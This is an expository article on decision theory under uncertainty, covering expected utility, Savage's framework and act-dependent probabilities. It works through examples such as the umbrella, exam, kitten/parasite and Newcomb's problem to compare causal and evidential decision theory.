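# Reasoning about actions under stochastic consequences: how an agent should model the effect of its choices on the world

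## Acts, states and uncertain outcomes

Reasoning about actions under stochastic, or random, consequences means working out what each available choice could lead to when the result depends partly on chance. The agent is whoever or whatever makes the choice, such as a person, a company, a robot or a computer program. Philosophers, economists and statisticians study this problem as decision theory. In artificial intelligence, it arises in planning, where a program must find a course of action that serves its goals, and in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trying actions and keeping track of the results. Their methods differ considerably but rest on the same few ideas, which a decision about an umbrella can introduce.

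A woman is about to leave for work. It may rain, which she can't control. She can take her umbrella or leave it at home. If it rains and she has the umbrella, she will probably stay dry, though a gust may turn it inside out. What happens to her depends on the weather, what she does and luck.

Taking the umbrella and leaving it are her *acts*, the options open to an agent at a moment of choice. A *state* is a description of the features of the world that affect what an act leads to, here rain or no rain. An *outcome* is what results from an act in a state, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. Staying dry with a useless umbrella under one arm is a different outcome from staying dry with both hands free, if she minds the difference. This way of dividing up a decision owes most to the statistician Leonard Savage. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage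 (1972) defined a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed" and an outcome, which he called a consequence, as "anything that may happen to the person".

### Utility and probability

To compare her acts, the woman needs to know how good each outcome is, so counting successes is not enough. As artint.info's *Planning with Uncertainty* points out, an agent whose goal was to minimise its chance of injury in a car accident would not even walk down a sidewalk. The agent has to weigh outcomes against each other, and *utility* is the number that expresses how much it values each one.

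The usual way to find these numbers is with gambles, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose "dry, hands free" has utility 100 and "soaked" has utility 0. To find the utility of "dry, with a useless umbrella", we offer the woman a gamble between the other two outcomes and vary the odds. If she is indifferent between the useless umbrella and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of "dry, hands free" and an 80 per cent chance of "soaked", the useless umbrella has utility 20. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so adding ten to every utility or doubling them all changes no decision. An outcome worse than a soaking gets a negative number. Nobody can compare one person's 20 with another's without further assumptions.

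She also needs *probabilities*, numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 over all the states. People have long disagreed about what probabilities measure, and Savage sorted their views into three classes. In the first, probability applies only to repeatable events such as coin tosses. In the second, it is the degree to which evidence logically supports a proposition. In the third, which Savage adopted, it is a particular individual's confidence, so two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ. This personal view suits decisions because an agent can choose only by what it believes. It also allows a practical test, since if the woman would rather stake a prize on a dry day than on a wet one, she thinks the dry day more likely.

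### Expected utility in two forms

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard advice of decision theory is to choose an act with the highest expected utility.

In Savage's form, an act and a state together fix the outcome. Formally an act *is* a function from states to outcomes, and two acts with the same outcome in every state count as one. Luck must then go into the description of the state, so the wind has to appear beside the rain:

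| | No rain (0.7) | Rain, no gust (0.27) | Rain and a gust (0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, useless umbrella: 20 | dry under umbrella: 80 | soaked, umbrella broken: −20 |
| Leave umbrella | dry, hands free: 100 | soaked: 0 | soaked: 0 |

Most of these numbers come from artint.info's *Sequential Decisions*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence. Their example has no wind, and an umbrella in the rain is worth a flat 70. With a(s) for the outcome of act a in state s, the formula is

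EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × u(a(s))

Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 0.7 × 20 + 0.27 × 80 + 0.03 × (−20) = 35. Leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 = 70, which is twice as high, so she should leave it.

The other form keeps the two plain states, rain and no rain, and lets each pair of act and state lead to a probability distribution over outcomes. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced it in 1963. The University of Pittsburgh's *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025), a set of lecture slides, explains it as a horse race followed by a spin of a roulette wheel. People may disagree about which horse will win, while the odds on the wheel are the same for everyone, and which wheel spins can depend on the winning horse. The formula now has two sums:

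EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × Σₒ P(o | s, a) × u(o)

Here P(o | s, a) is the probability of outcome o in state s if the agent performs a. In the rain, the umbrella holds with probability 0.9 and breaks with probability 0.1, so taking it is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−20) = 70, the textbook's figure. Averaging over the weather gives 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 = 35, as before. The slides also show that the two sums can be combined into one, because adding up P(s) × P(o | s, a) over the states gives the overall probability of each outcome under the act, and only those probabilities matter for the choice.

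Sometimes the chances depend on what the agent does. artint.info's *One-Off Decisions* describes a delivery robot that can take a short way, with a 0.2 probability of an accident on the stairs, or a long way, with a 0.01 probability of an accident. It can also wear pads, which make an accident less severe but add weight.

| | Utility if accident | Utility if none | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
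| Short way, pads | 35 | 95 | 83 |
| Short way, no pads | 3 | 100 | 80.6 |
| Long way, pads | 30 | 75 | 74.55 |
| Long way, no pads | 0 | 80 | 79.2 |

The robot does best by wearing pads and taking the short way, even though an accident is twenty times as likely there as on the long way. Because the probability of an accident depends on the route, the accident would make a poor "state" in Savage's form, where the probability of a state must stay the same whatever the agent does.

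Savage believed that his own form could cover every case. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must break a sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer for inspection, or throw it away. The sixth egg may be good or rotten, which gives two states. If the cook also does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet, Savage answered that there are four states, one for each combination of the two unknowns.

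Savage's argument for taking an average is a theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If an agent's preferences among acts obey six axioms, it chooses as though it were maximising expected utility, with a unique set of probabilities and with utilities that are unique once someone picks a zero and a unit. One axiom requires that the agent can rank any two acts and that its rankings never form a cycle. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires the agent to compare two acts without considering the states in which they have the same outcome.

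Many sensible people violate the sure-thing principle. In a version of the economist Maurice Allais's example, many prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prizes, although both options changed in the same way. It is still disputed whether the people or the principle is at fault. Planning and reinforcement learning methods mostly assume that an action should be judged by its average outcome.

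### Evidence, and plans that use it

Now suppose the woman can look at a forecast before she decides. In the artint.info example, the forecast for days that turn out dry is sunny with probability 0.7, cloudy with probability 0.2 and rainy with probability 0.1. For days that turn out wet, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.6.

These are *conditional probabilities*. P(A | B), the probability of A given B, is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of B. The woman has the probability of each forecast given the weather and needs the reverse. Bayes' rule turns one into the other:

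P(rain | forecast) = P(forecast | rain) × P(rain) / P(forecast)

A rainy forecast on a wet day has probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and on a dry day 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Rainy forecasts therefore turn up with probability 0.25, and given one, the probability of rain is 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72. The same sum for each forecast gives:

| Forecast | Probability of forecast | Probability of rain given forecast | Take | Leave |
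|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.535 | 0.08 | 24.2 | 91.6 |
| Cloudy | 0.215 | 0.35 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Rainy | 0.25 | 0.72 | 56 | 28 |

With these utilities, the umbrella is worth carrying only when the probability of rain exceeds about 0.53. Clouds in the forecast raise that probability slightly, but not enough to change what she should do.

She now needs a *policy*, a rule that gives an act for each situation she may face. (Some policies give probabilities over acts instead.) With three forecasts and two acts, there are eight policies that don't randomize. The best is to take the umbrella only when the forecast is rainy. Its expected utility is 77, compared with 70 for always leaving the umbrella at home, so access to the forecast is worth 7. With a bad policy, she can do worse than if she ignored the forecast. Taking the umbrella only when the forecast is cloudy, for example, has an expected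 utility of about 64.

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, a policy must specify an act for every possible history of acts and observations, so the number of policies grows very fast. In an example from artint.info, an agent may hear a report of people leaving a building, can check for smoke, and must decide whether to call the fire department. There are 1,024 policies even though every variable has only two values.

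Savage treated choosing a whole policy as a single decision, an approach he summed up with the proverb "Look before you leap". He also thought the principle "utterly ridiculous" if taken to its logical end, since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People manage to follow it by confining their attention to a small part of the world.

### Diagrams of influence

To see which probabilities a decision calls for, it helps to draw the variables with an arrow wherever one influences another:

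weather → forecast → act → outcome

weather → outcome

wind → outcome

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses the formal version of such a drawing, a causal graph, in which the arrows never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and each variable has a probability distribution given its parents. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of any complete course of events. For example, under the best policy, the probability of rain, a rainy forecast, an umbrella in hand and no gust is 0.3 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.162.

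An agent can reason against the direction of the arrows, from an effect to its cause, but changing the effect does not change the cause. The woman used Bayes' rule to reason from the forecast back to the weather, but posting a false forecast of sunshine would not prevent rain.

Arrows into the act are where the conventions diverge. In the decision networks of artint.info, an arrow into a decision marks what the agent will know when it decides. The decision itself has no probability, because the agent simply sets it. Everitt and colleagues treat the act as one more event in the world. In their graph for a single decision, a *hidden state*, meaning the part of the state that the agent does not observe when it chooses, influences both the act and the outcome, so that

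P(s, a, o) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(o | s, a)

The difference is easy to miss in the umbrella case. A neighbour who knows the woman's policy and sees her with an umbrella can raise their estimate of the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.72, though the umbrella does not cause rain. The woman learns nothing about the rain from her own choice, since she has read the forecast. An agent that cannot observe what is influencing it has a harder problem, because its own action can be evidence about that influence. Everitt and colleagues give the example of looking at cat pictures, which is a way to procrastinate and may also be evidence of bad air in the room.

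### Three questions

Before using any of these formulas, the modeler has to decide what to include in the model. A person who cares about the one brown egg in a dozen can model that egg alone, with two states, or the whole dozen, with 4,096. Savage held that the larger world does no harm in principle and that the smaller one is often simpler, but he admitted that he had no general criterion for choosing between them. The modeler makes the same kind of decision when putting the gust in the state or in the chances attached to the act, and when choosing a transition model, which gives the probabilities that an act will turn one state into the next.

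Everitt and colleagues write the rule of choice as maximising Σₒ Pₐ(o) × u(o), where Pₐ is the probability distribution that goes with act a, and point out that the rule is incomplete until someone specifies Pₐ. Causal decision theory (CDT) bases Pₐ on what the act would bring about, while evidential decision theory (EDT) bases it on what one should expect given that the agent performs the act. The two theories agree about the woman's umbrella once she has seen the forecast, but they can disagree about the cat pictures.

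When one decision follows another, an agent must predict its own later choices to evaluate the first. As artint.info notes, a medical test may hurt the patient and be worth having only for the treatment it makes possible. Its value therefore depends on what the doctor will do with the result. If the doctor will prescribe the same drug whatever the result, the patient is better off without the test.

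## Dividing uncertainty between the state of the world and the result of the act

The delivery robot's accident would have made a poor state because its probability depends on the route. A modeler who overlooks this kind of dependence can end up recommending the wrong act, as a student's decision about an exam shows. Passing is worth 100 to her and studying costs her 10. She will pass with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.3 if she doesn't. Suppose she takes "pass" and "fail" as the states:

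| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 90 | −10 |
| Don't study | 100 | 0 |

In each column she is better off by 10 if she doesn't study. An act that does better than another in every state *dominates* it, and it seems obvious that nobody should choose a dominated act. But studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80, while not studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 = 30.

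The dominance argument fails because it compares the acts one column at a time, as though her choice did not affect which column she ends up in. If the probability p of passing is the same for both acts, studying is worth 100p − 10 and not studying is worth 100p, so studying is worse for every value of p. Studying helps only by making the "pass" column more likely.

Dominance is a safe guide when the acts don't affect the state of the world. Savage's example was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win the next election, and also if he knew the Republicans would. He can buy now, since his purchase won't affect who wins. According to *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023), Savage introduced the sure-thing principle as an informal dominance condition and used it to motivate two of his axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that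 the principle is reasonable only if the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act.

Richard Bradley's *Decision Problems* lists three conditions that a decision table must meet before Savage's theory applies to it. The act and the state together must determine the outcome. The states must be independent of the act, both causally and in probability. The value of an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs or on the act that led to it. A decision about health insurance, with "good health" and "poor health" as states, can easily break the second and third conditions. People with insurance may take less care of themselves, which economists call *moral hazard*, and the same income may be worth more or less to someone who is ill than to someone who is healthy.

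The modeler can try to find better states. For a smoker deciding whether to quit, the encyclopedia suggests replacing "lives long" and "dies young" with the ways in which the smoker's body might react to smoking. In the insurance example, Bradley would need all the genetic, environmental and historical factors that link buying a policy to later health, which few people could list. He also finds that the conditions conflict, because coarse outcomes make it easiest to say what follows from each state, but outcomes must be detailed to have the same value in every state.

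Savage's approach is also circular. He wanted to work out an agent's beliefs from its preferences, but whoever sets up the table must already know which states the agent believes are independent of its acts.

### Probabilities that depend on the act

The simplest repair is to keep "pass" and "fail" and give each act its own probabilities:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability of state s if the agent performs a, and u(a, s) is the utility of the result. This is the calculation that gave 80 and 30.

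In 1965, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory on this basis in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. Rain is a state for a farmer and an outcome for a shaman who performs rain dances, so Jeffrey saw no reason to fix the division in advance. The agent needs to know only how probable each consequence is given the act, not what would follow from the act in every state. Jeffrey also objected to treating every function from states to outcomes as an act. *Decision Problems* illustrates the objection with a traveller who may be able to arrive on time if traffic is light and late if it is heavy, although no bus will get her there late in light traffic and on time in heavy traffic.

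Economists needed act-dependent probabilities for insurance and employment contracts, where one party's care or effort changes the odds for the other. Karni (2008) gives axioms for such an agent in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*. His model replaces states with "effects", which determine how a bet pays out and whose probabilities the agent can influence. For example, someone who gets a high cholesterol reading may start a diet and buy life insurance. The diet is an action, the person's later health is an effect, and the insurance is a bet on that effect. The model also allows for uncertainty that the agent can't influence. A woman who tests positive for a dangerous mutation may have her ovaries removed, which lowers her risk of cancer but doesn't change the probability that she carries the mutation.

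One objection is that influence makes the usual test of belief, which looks at which event an agent would rather bet on, unreliable. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, describes a manager who advises a colleague on whether to promote someone. Her advice can bring the probability of promotion anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose that advice costs her nothing and that she values money in proportion to its amount. A bet that pays her $100 if the person is promoted is then worth $75 to her, because she will recommend promotion, and a $100 bet on refusal is also worth $75, because she will advise against it. An observer who took these prices for probabilities would conclude that promotion and refusal each have probability 0.75.

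The economist Jacques Drèze, who published a paper on the problem in 1961, found another sign of influence. In Anscombe and Aumann's horse race with roulette wheels, a spectator does not care whether the race or the spin comes first. An owner who can affect the race would rather have the wheels spun first, to know what each race result would pay before deciding which one to work for.

Several decision theorists have concluded that Savage's approach is useless in such cases. Baccelli thinks this goes too far. He separates the bet from the hidden action that affects the event, and supposes that the manager values each bet at the highest expected utility that her influence allows. This rule reverses a well-studied one for cautious agents, who value a bet at the lowest expected utility over a range of probabilities. An observer can therefore describe her behaviour with Savage's states and bets,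 though not with a single set of probabilities. Baccelli describes what an outsider can learn from her bets, while most of his opponents ask what she ought to do. The difficulty is much smaller for an agent making its own decision, because the student does not have to infer from her own bets whether studying helps.

A more serious objection is that "the probability of s if the agent performs a" means different things in causal and evidential decision theory. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay comparing Savage with Jeffrey, treats the choice between such meanings as part of the decision rule, which a framework like Jeffrey's can leave open.

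### States as functions from acts to outcomes

The other repair keeps Savage's independent states but changes what they describe. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, begin with a question that a person weighing a major decision would ask about each act, namely what would happen if she performed it. A full list of answers assigns one outcome to each act, so it is a function from acts to outcomes, and the modeler can use these functions as the states. The exam has four:

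| | Would pass either way | Would pass only if she studied | Would pass only if she didn't | Would fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 90 | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| Don't study | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The dominance argument no longer applies, because studying is better by 90 in the second column. Studying also cannot move her to another column, since each column already specifies how she would do with and without it.

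This construction can produce Savage's own states. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, rebuilds the omelet problem from the cook's acts and their observable results, and gets four states. In two of them, the egg would be found good if broken into the bowl but rotten if broken into the saucer, or the reverse. A cook who trusts both inspections gives those two states probability zero, which leaves Savage's "good" and "rotten".

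For the exam, the figures do not fix the probabilities of the four states. Let h be the probability that she would pass only if she didn't study, perhaps because studying would leave her exhausted. Her chance of passing without study is 0.3, so she would pass either way with probability 0.3 − h. Her chance with study is 0.9, so she would pass only if she studied with probability 0.6 + h. That leaves 0.1 − h for failing either way. No probability can be negative, so h must lie between 0 and 0.1. Here are three of the possibilities:

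| | Studying never hurts | The two results are independent | Studying hurts as often as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pass either way | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Would pass only if she studied | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Would pass only if she didn't | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Would fail either way | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0 |

In every case studying is worth 80 and not studying is worth 30, because h cancels out when we add up the columns in which each act leads to a pass.

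An experiment would not reveal h. A school could tell half its students, chosen at random, to study and the other half not to, and it would learn the two pass rates accurately. But each student takes the exam only once, so nobody sees how the same student does both with and without studying. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) makes the same point about medical trials, which identify the distribution of outcomes under each treatment but not the joint distribution. The trials can only bound the probability that a treatment leaves a patient worse off than the alternative would have.

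### What the missing number decides

An agent that cares only about what actually happens to it can ignore h, but h matters for judgments about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose the act is no evidence about the state. If the student didn't study and failed, the probability that she would have passed by studying is (0.6 + h) / 0.7, which is at least 0.86, so she has good reason for regret. If she studied and failed, the probability that she would have passed without studying is h / 0.1, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

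Some agents care about such comparisons when they choose. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives the example of a judge who can release a defendant or impose cash bail. Suppose that 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest after release and 6/7 would avoid it under bail. If the two results are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 1/7 of cases and causes one in 5/42. A judge who gives a prevented rearrest half the weight of one that bail causes will value bail at 1/2 × 1/7 − 5/42 = −1/21 and choose release, even though more defendants will be rearrested than under bail. If instead bail never causes a rearrest, it prevents one in 1/42 of cases, and the same judge should impose it. The rearrest rates are the same in both calculations, so the judge's choice depends on the missing number.

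The figures come from a game of Russian roulette. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil used it to argue that such utilities are incoherent, since with these weights a player would prefer a gun that kills with probability 1/6 to one that kills with probability 1/7. Koch and colleagues answer that the weights are odd for roulette but defensible in court. They also prove that the agent's preferences obey the usual axioms of expected utility, provided that we describe each result in full, including what the other acts would have led to. The preferences violate the axioms only when we look at the realised outcomes alone. Regret can explain choices like those in Allais's example, because winning nothing is worse for someone who has turned down a certain prize. The proof shows only that these preferences are consistent, and it also applies to the roulette player who picks the deadlier gun.

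One way to use such utilities without the missing number is to compute the best and worst cases, but this may not settle the decision. Another is to use a utility that is a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome of each act. Koch and Imai had proved earlier that only utilities of this form have an expected value that the separate distributions always determine. An agent with such a utility can care about what the other acts would have produced, but not about which results occur together. When there are only two acts, it always ranks them the same way as some agent that cares only about realised outcomes.

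Critics of states as functions object that nobody can observe one, and Karni accepts this. A patient who has surgery at Johns Hopkins never finds out how the same operation would have gone at the Mayo Clinic, and learns only that the true state is one of those in which surgery at Johns Hopkins has the result it had. If the exam result depends on future luck, there may also be no fact about how the student would have done after the other choice. Koch and colleagues reply that their results need only a joint probability distribution, whether or not each person's results are fixed in advance. That is enough for the mathematics, but it leaves open where a modeler would get the distribution. Writing the result as a function of the act and a random noise term leads to the same difficulty.

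Savage's theorem also poses a problem because it requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including some that make no sense. In *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, Schipper (2016) considers a problem with two acts and two outcomes, which has four states and sixteen such functions, and finds that only four of the functions make sense. In the exam example, one of the other twelve would have the student pass even in the state where she fails whatever she does.

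Schipper considers three responses and finds a cost in each:

- The modeler can keep only the states in which every outcome is within reach of some act. That would be impossible for the exam. The student would have to pass only if she studied with probability 0.9 and only if she didn't with probability 0.3, which add up to more than 1.
- Keeping only the four sensible functions leaves too few choices to reveal what the agent believes.
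- If the modeler allows the incoherent functions, it is hard to say what a choice between them means, although people do sign contracts that contradict themselves.

Karni has a partial answer, which he applies to a case Robert Aumann put to Savage in 1971. A man's wife needs a dangerous operation, and he can bet $100 either on her survival or on a coin toss. He may prefer the bet on her survival even if he gives both events the same probability, because the money would mean little to him without her. Savage replied that he could imagine that she "dies medically and yet is restored in good health". In Karni's version, the state is that she would die under any treatment now available, and the husband only has to imagine a new treatment that would save her. This is much easier to make sense of, but Karni admits that if she had the imaginary treatment instead of the real operation, nobody could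 settle a bet on the operation's result.

Act-dependent probabilities are the better choice for most decisions because they require no more information than the agent needs. Treating states as functions is worth the extra work when the decision involves regret, harm or credit.

### Choosing, trying and performing

Both repairs start from a list of acts, and the modeler can get that list wrong too. Suppose a woman has to leave a building and has time for one attempt. Getting out by the door is worth 100, getting out by the window is worth 50 because she will get hurt, and staying inside is worth 0. The door is jammed and will open with probability 0.2, while she can get through the window with probability 0.9.

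If her acts are "leave by the door" and "leave by the window", the door is worth 100 and the window 50, because each act already includes getting out. If they are "push at the door" and "try the window", the door is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 and the window 0.9 × 50 = 45. The second list is the right one, since she can choose to push but can't choose whether the door opens.

Pollock (2003) argued in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents* that decision theory wrongly assumes agents can always do what they choose. In his example, you can have $10 for wiggling your left index finger in ten minutes' time or $100 for wiggling the right one, which is paralysed and may not recover by then. If you consider only what follows from each wiggle, you should choose the right finger, however unlikely it is to move.

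Pollock pointed out that attempts, like acts, can be impossible, so replacing every act with an attempt is not enough. If he shows you a wooden block, burns it in front of you and asks you to paint it red, nothing you do would count as trying. If he burned it without your knowledge, you might still try, so what an agent can try depends on its beliefs as well as on the world.

We also cannot multiply the value of a successful act by its chance of success, because a failed attempt may do harm. Suppose pushing at the door gives the woman bruises worth −5, whether or not it opens. Success is then worth 95, and multiplying by the 0.2 chance of success gives 19. The correct figure is 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15.

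Pollock's own proposal was

EU(A) = P(can try A) × [EV(try A | can try A) − EV(do nothing | can try A)]

where EV is an expected value. He subtracts the value of doing nothing because some benefits come whatever the agent does. Suppose you will get $10 in any case. Act A would bring another $10, but you have only a 0.5 chance of being able to try it, while act B is sure to bring another $1. Multiplying the totals by the chances gives 0.5 × 20 = 10 for A and 11 for B, which is the wrong order. The extra amounts give 5 for A and 1 for B.

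The condition "can try A" matters because being able to act may be evidence about the state of the world. In a war game, a plane on an undefended airstrip may not survive until its owner wants to use it. If it survives, the enemy's air force is more likely to be damaged already, and an attack is more likely to succeed.

A defender of the standard theory could reply that the paralysed finger and the burned block belong in the description of the state, and that the modeler chose the wrong acts. Pollock thought that no list of acts would be safe from failure. But he also showed that his formula ranks acts in the same order as the standard theory ranks policies of the form "try A if you can, and otherwise do nothing" by expected value. An agent can adopt such a policy even when it is unsure what it will be able to try, so Pollock's view is closer to the standard theory than it first appears.

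However, doing nothing is often a poor fallback. Suppose that pushing at the door carries no penalty after all, but smoke will block the way to the window with probability 0.5, and the woman would find out in time to turn back. Under Pollock's formula, going to the window is worth 0.5 × 45 = 22.5, slightly more than the door's 20. Going to the window and turning back to the door if the way is blocked is worth 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 20 = 32.5. Pollock concluded that agents often have to choose their actions in groups, as plans.

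## Which probability to attach to an act

People who take cough medicine cough more than people who don't. This isn't a reason to avoid the medicine, because colds cause both the coughing and the use of the medicine. A cold is a *confounder* here, a factor that influences both the act and the outcome and so correlates them without the act causing the outcome. Someone who knows she has a cold can ignore the correlation. If she can't observe the confounder, CDT and EDT differ on whether she should treat her own act as evidence of it.

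As before, when a hidden state s influences both the act a and the outcome o, a complete course of events has probability P(s) × P(a | s) × P(o | s, a). An agent that follows EDT *conditions* on the act, which means that it treats the act as evidence about s. By Bayes' rule, the hidden state then has probability P(s | a) = P(s) × P(a | s) / P(a), so the probability of an outcome is

P(o | a) = Σₛ P(o | s, a) × P(s | a)

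An agent that follows CDT *intervenes* on the act, which means that it treats the act as something set from outside the model. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(a). To compute the result, we delete the factor P(a | s), since the hidden state no longer has any say in what the agent does, and put the chosen act into the factors that remain. This leaves P(s) × P(o | s, a), and adding up over the states gives

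P(o | do(a)) = Σₛ P(o | s, a) × P(s)

The two formulas differ only in their last term. The act changes the agent's beliefs about the hidden state under EDT but not under CDT. A long record of what people did and what happened to them is enough to estimate P(o | a), while the do-operator is undefined without a causal graph. However, EDT cannot evaluate an act that the agent is certain not to perform, because P(o | a) is undefined when P(a) = 0.

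### The kitten and the parasite

Everitt and colleagues work through both formulas for a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone hands the agent a kitten, and the agent can pet it or not. Half of all agents have the parasite. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Petting is worth 1 and the illness costs 10:

| | Infected (0.5) | Healthy (0.5) |
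|---|---|---|
| Pet | −9 | 1 |
| Don't pet | −10 | 0 |

Petting and infection occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and petting occurs with probability 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The probability of infection given petting is therefore 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.2 for an agent that doesn't pet. EDT uses these two figures:

- Pet: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- Don't pet: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

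CDT uses the original probability of 0.5 for both acts:

- Pet: 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4
- Don't pet: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

So an agent that follows EDT leaves the kitten alone, while one that follows CDT pets it. Under EDT, petting gains 1 from the pleasure and loses 6 because it makes the illness look 0.6 more probable. The EDT agent would still leave the kitten alone if the correlation were much weaker, with infected agents petting it with probability 0.56 and healthy ones with probability 0.44.

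Most people side with CDT here, since refusing to pet the kitten doesn't cure anyone. Philosophers used to discuss a problem with the same structure, the "smoking lesion", in which a brain lesion causes both smoking and cancer but smoking itself is harmless. Everitt and colleagues dropped that version because people know that smoking does cause cancer.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the two theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already predicted the agent's choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

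| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is wrong with probability 0.01, that the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty before we know what the agent does, and that utility is proportional to money. Given that the agent takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. Given that it takes both, the probability is 0.01. EDT therefore favours one box by a wide margin:

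- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

Under CDT the probability that the box is full stays at 0.5:

- One box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000
- Both boxes: 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,001,000 = 501,000

Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by exactly $1,000 whatever the probability that the box is full, because it yields $1,000 more in each column. The contents are already in place, so dominance reasoning is legitimate here, unlike in the student's argument against studying.

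With these prizes, EDT favours taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that milder versions of the problem are common, for example when an employer guesses whether an applicant will be trustworthy, and that a predictor might be especially accurate about a computer program if it can read the source code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes another version, in which two people who think alike must each decide, without contact, whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but each person's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate too.

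Philosophers are divided. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one. When David Bourget and David Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020, about 39 per cent favoured taking both and about 31 per cent favoured taking one.

### What would happen if

CDT is older than the do-operator, and its founders expressed the idea in several other ways. Gibbard and Harper, following a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker, replaced the conditional probability of an outcome with the probability of a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would happen if the agent performed the act:

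U(a) = Σₒ P(if a were performed, o would result) × u(o)

In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the agent would find a million if it took one box equals the probability that the million is there now.

This works only if we read the counterfactual in the right way. Suppose someone took both boxes and left with $1,000. We might say that if she had taken only the opaque box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be rich, or that the box would still have been empty. The first reading *backtracks*: it changes the past to fit the imagined act. CDT requires the second, which holds fixed everything the act does not influence. *Two-boxing is irrational*, which disputes CDT's conclusion, points out that ordinary English often backtracks. For example, we might say that if a man who insists on eight hours' sleep had got up at six instead of eight, he would have gone to bed earlier. But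 the paper accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they need.

Chance causes a deeper problem. On Stalnaker's account, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in the nearest possible world where the act is performed, meaning the one most like the actual world. If the act is a bet on a coin tossed afterwards, the coin lands heads in one such world and tails in another. Both match the actual world up to the toss, so neither is nearer.

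Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows how this can make the calculation go wrong. Suppose you can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. You will lose either $99 or $100. But if neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true, both counterfactuals have probability zero. The formula then gives the bet a value of zero, the same as refusing it, so it permits you to take a bet that loses at least $99.

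David Lewis and Brian Skyrms avoided the problem by moving chance out of the counterfactual. Lewis divided the possibilities into *dependency hypotheses*, each of which is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its acts. A hypothesis needs to say only what the chances would be under each act. Skyrms, who distrusted counterfactuals because they are ambiguous, divided the possibilities by the factors that the agent can't influence and that bear on the outcome. Within each of his cases, the agent averages over whatever it can influence. Writing K for a hypothesis or a case, and C for the things open to influence, the formula is

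U(a) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(C | K, a) × u(C, K, a)

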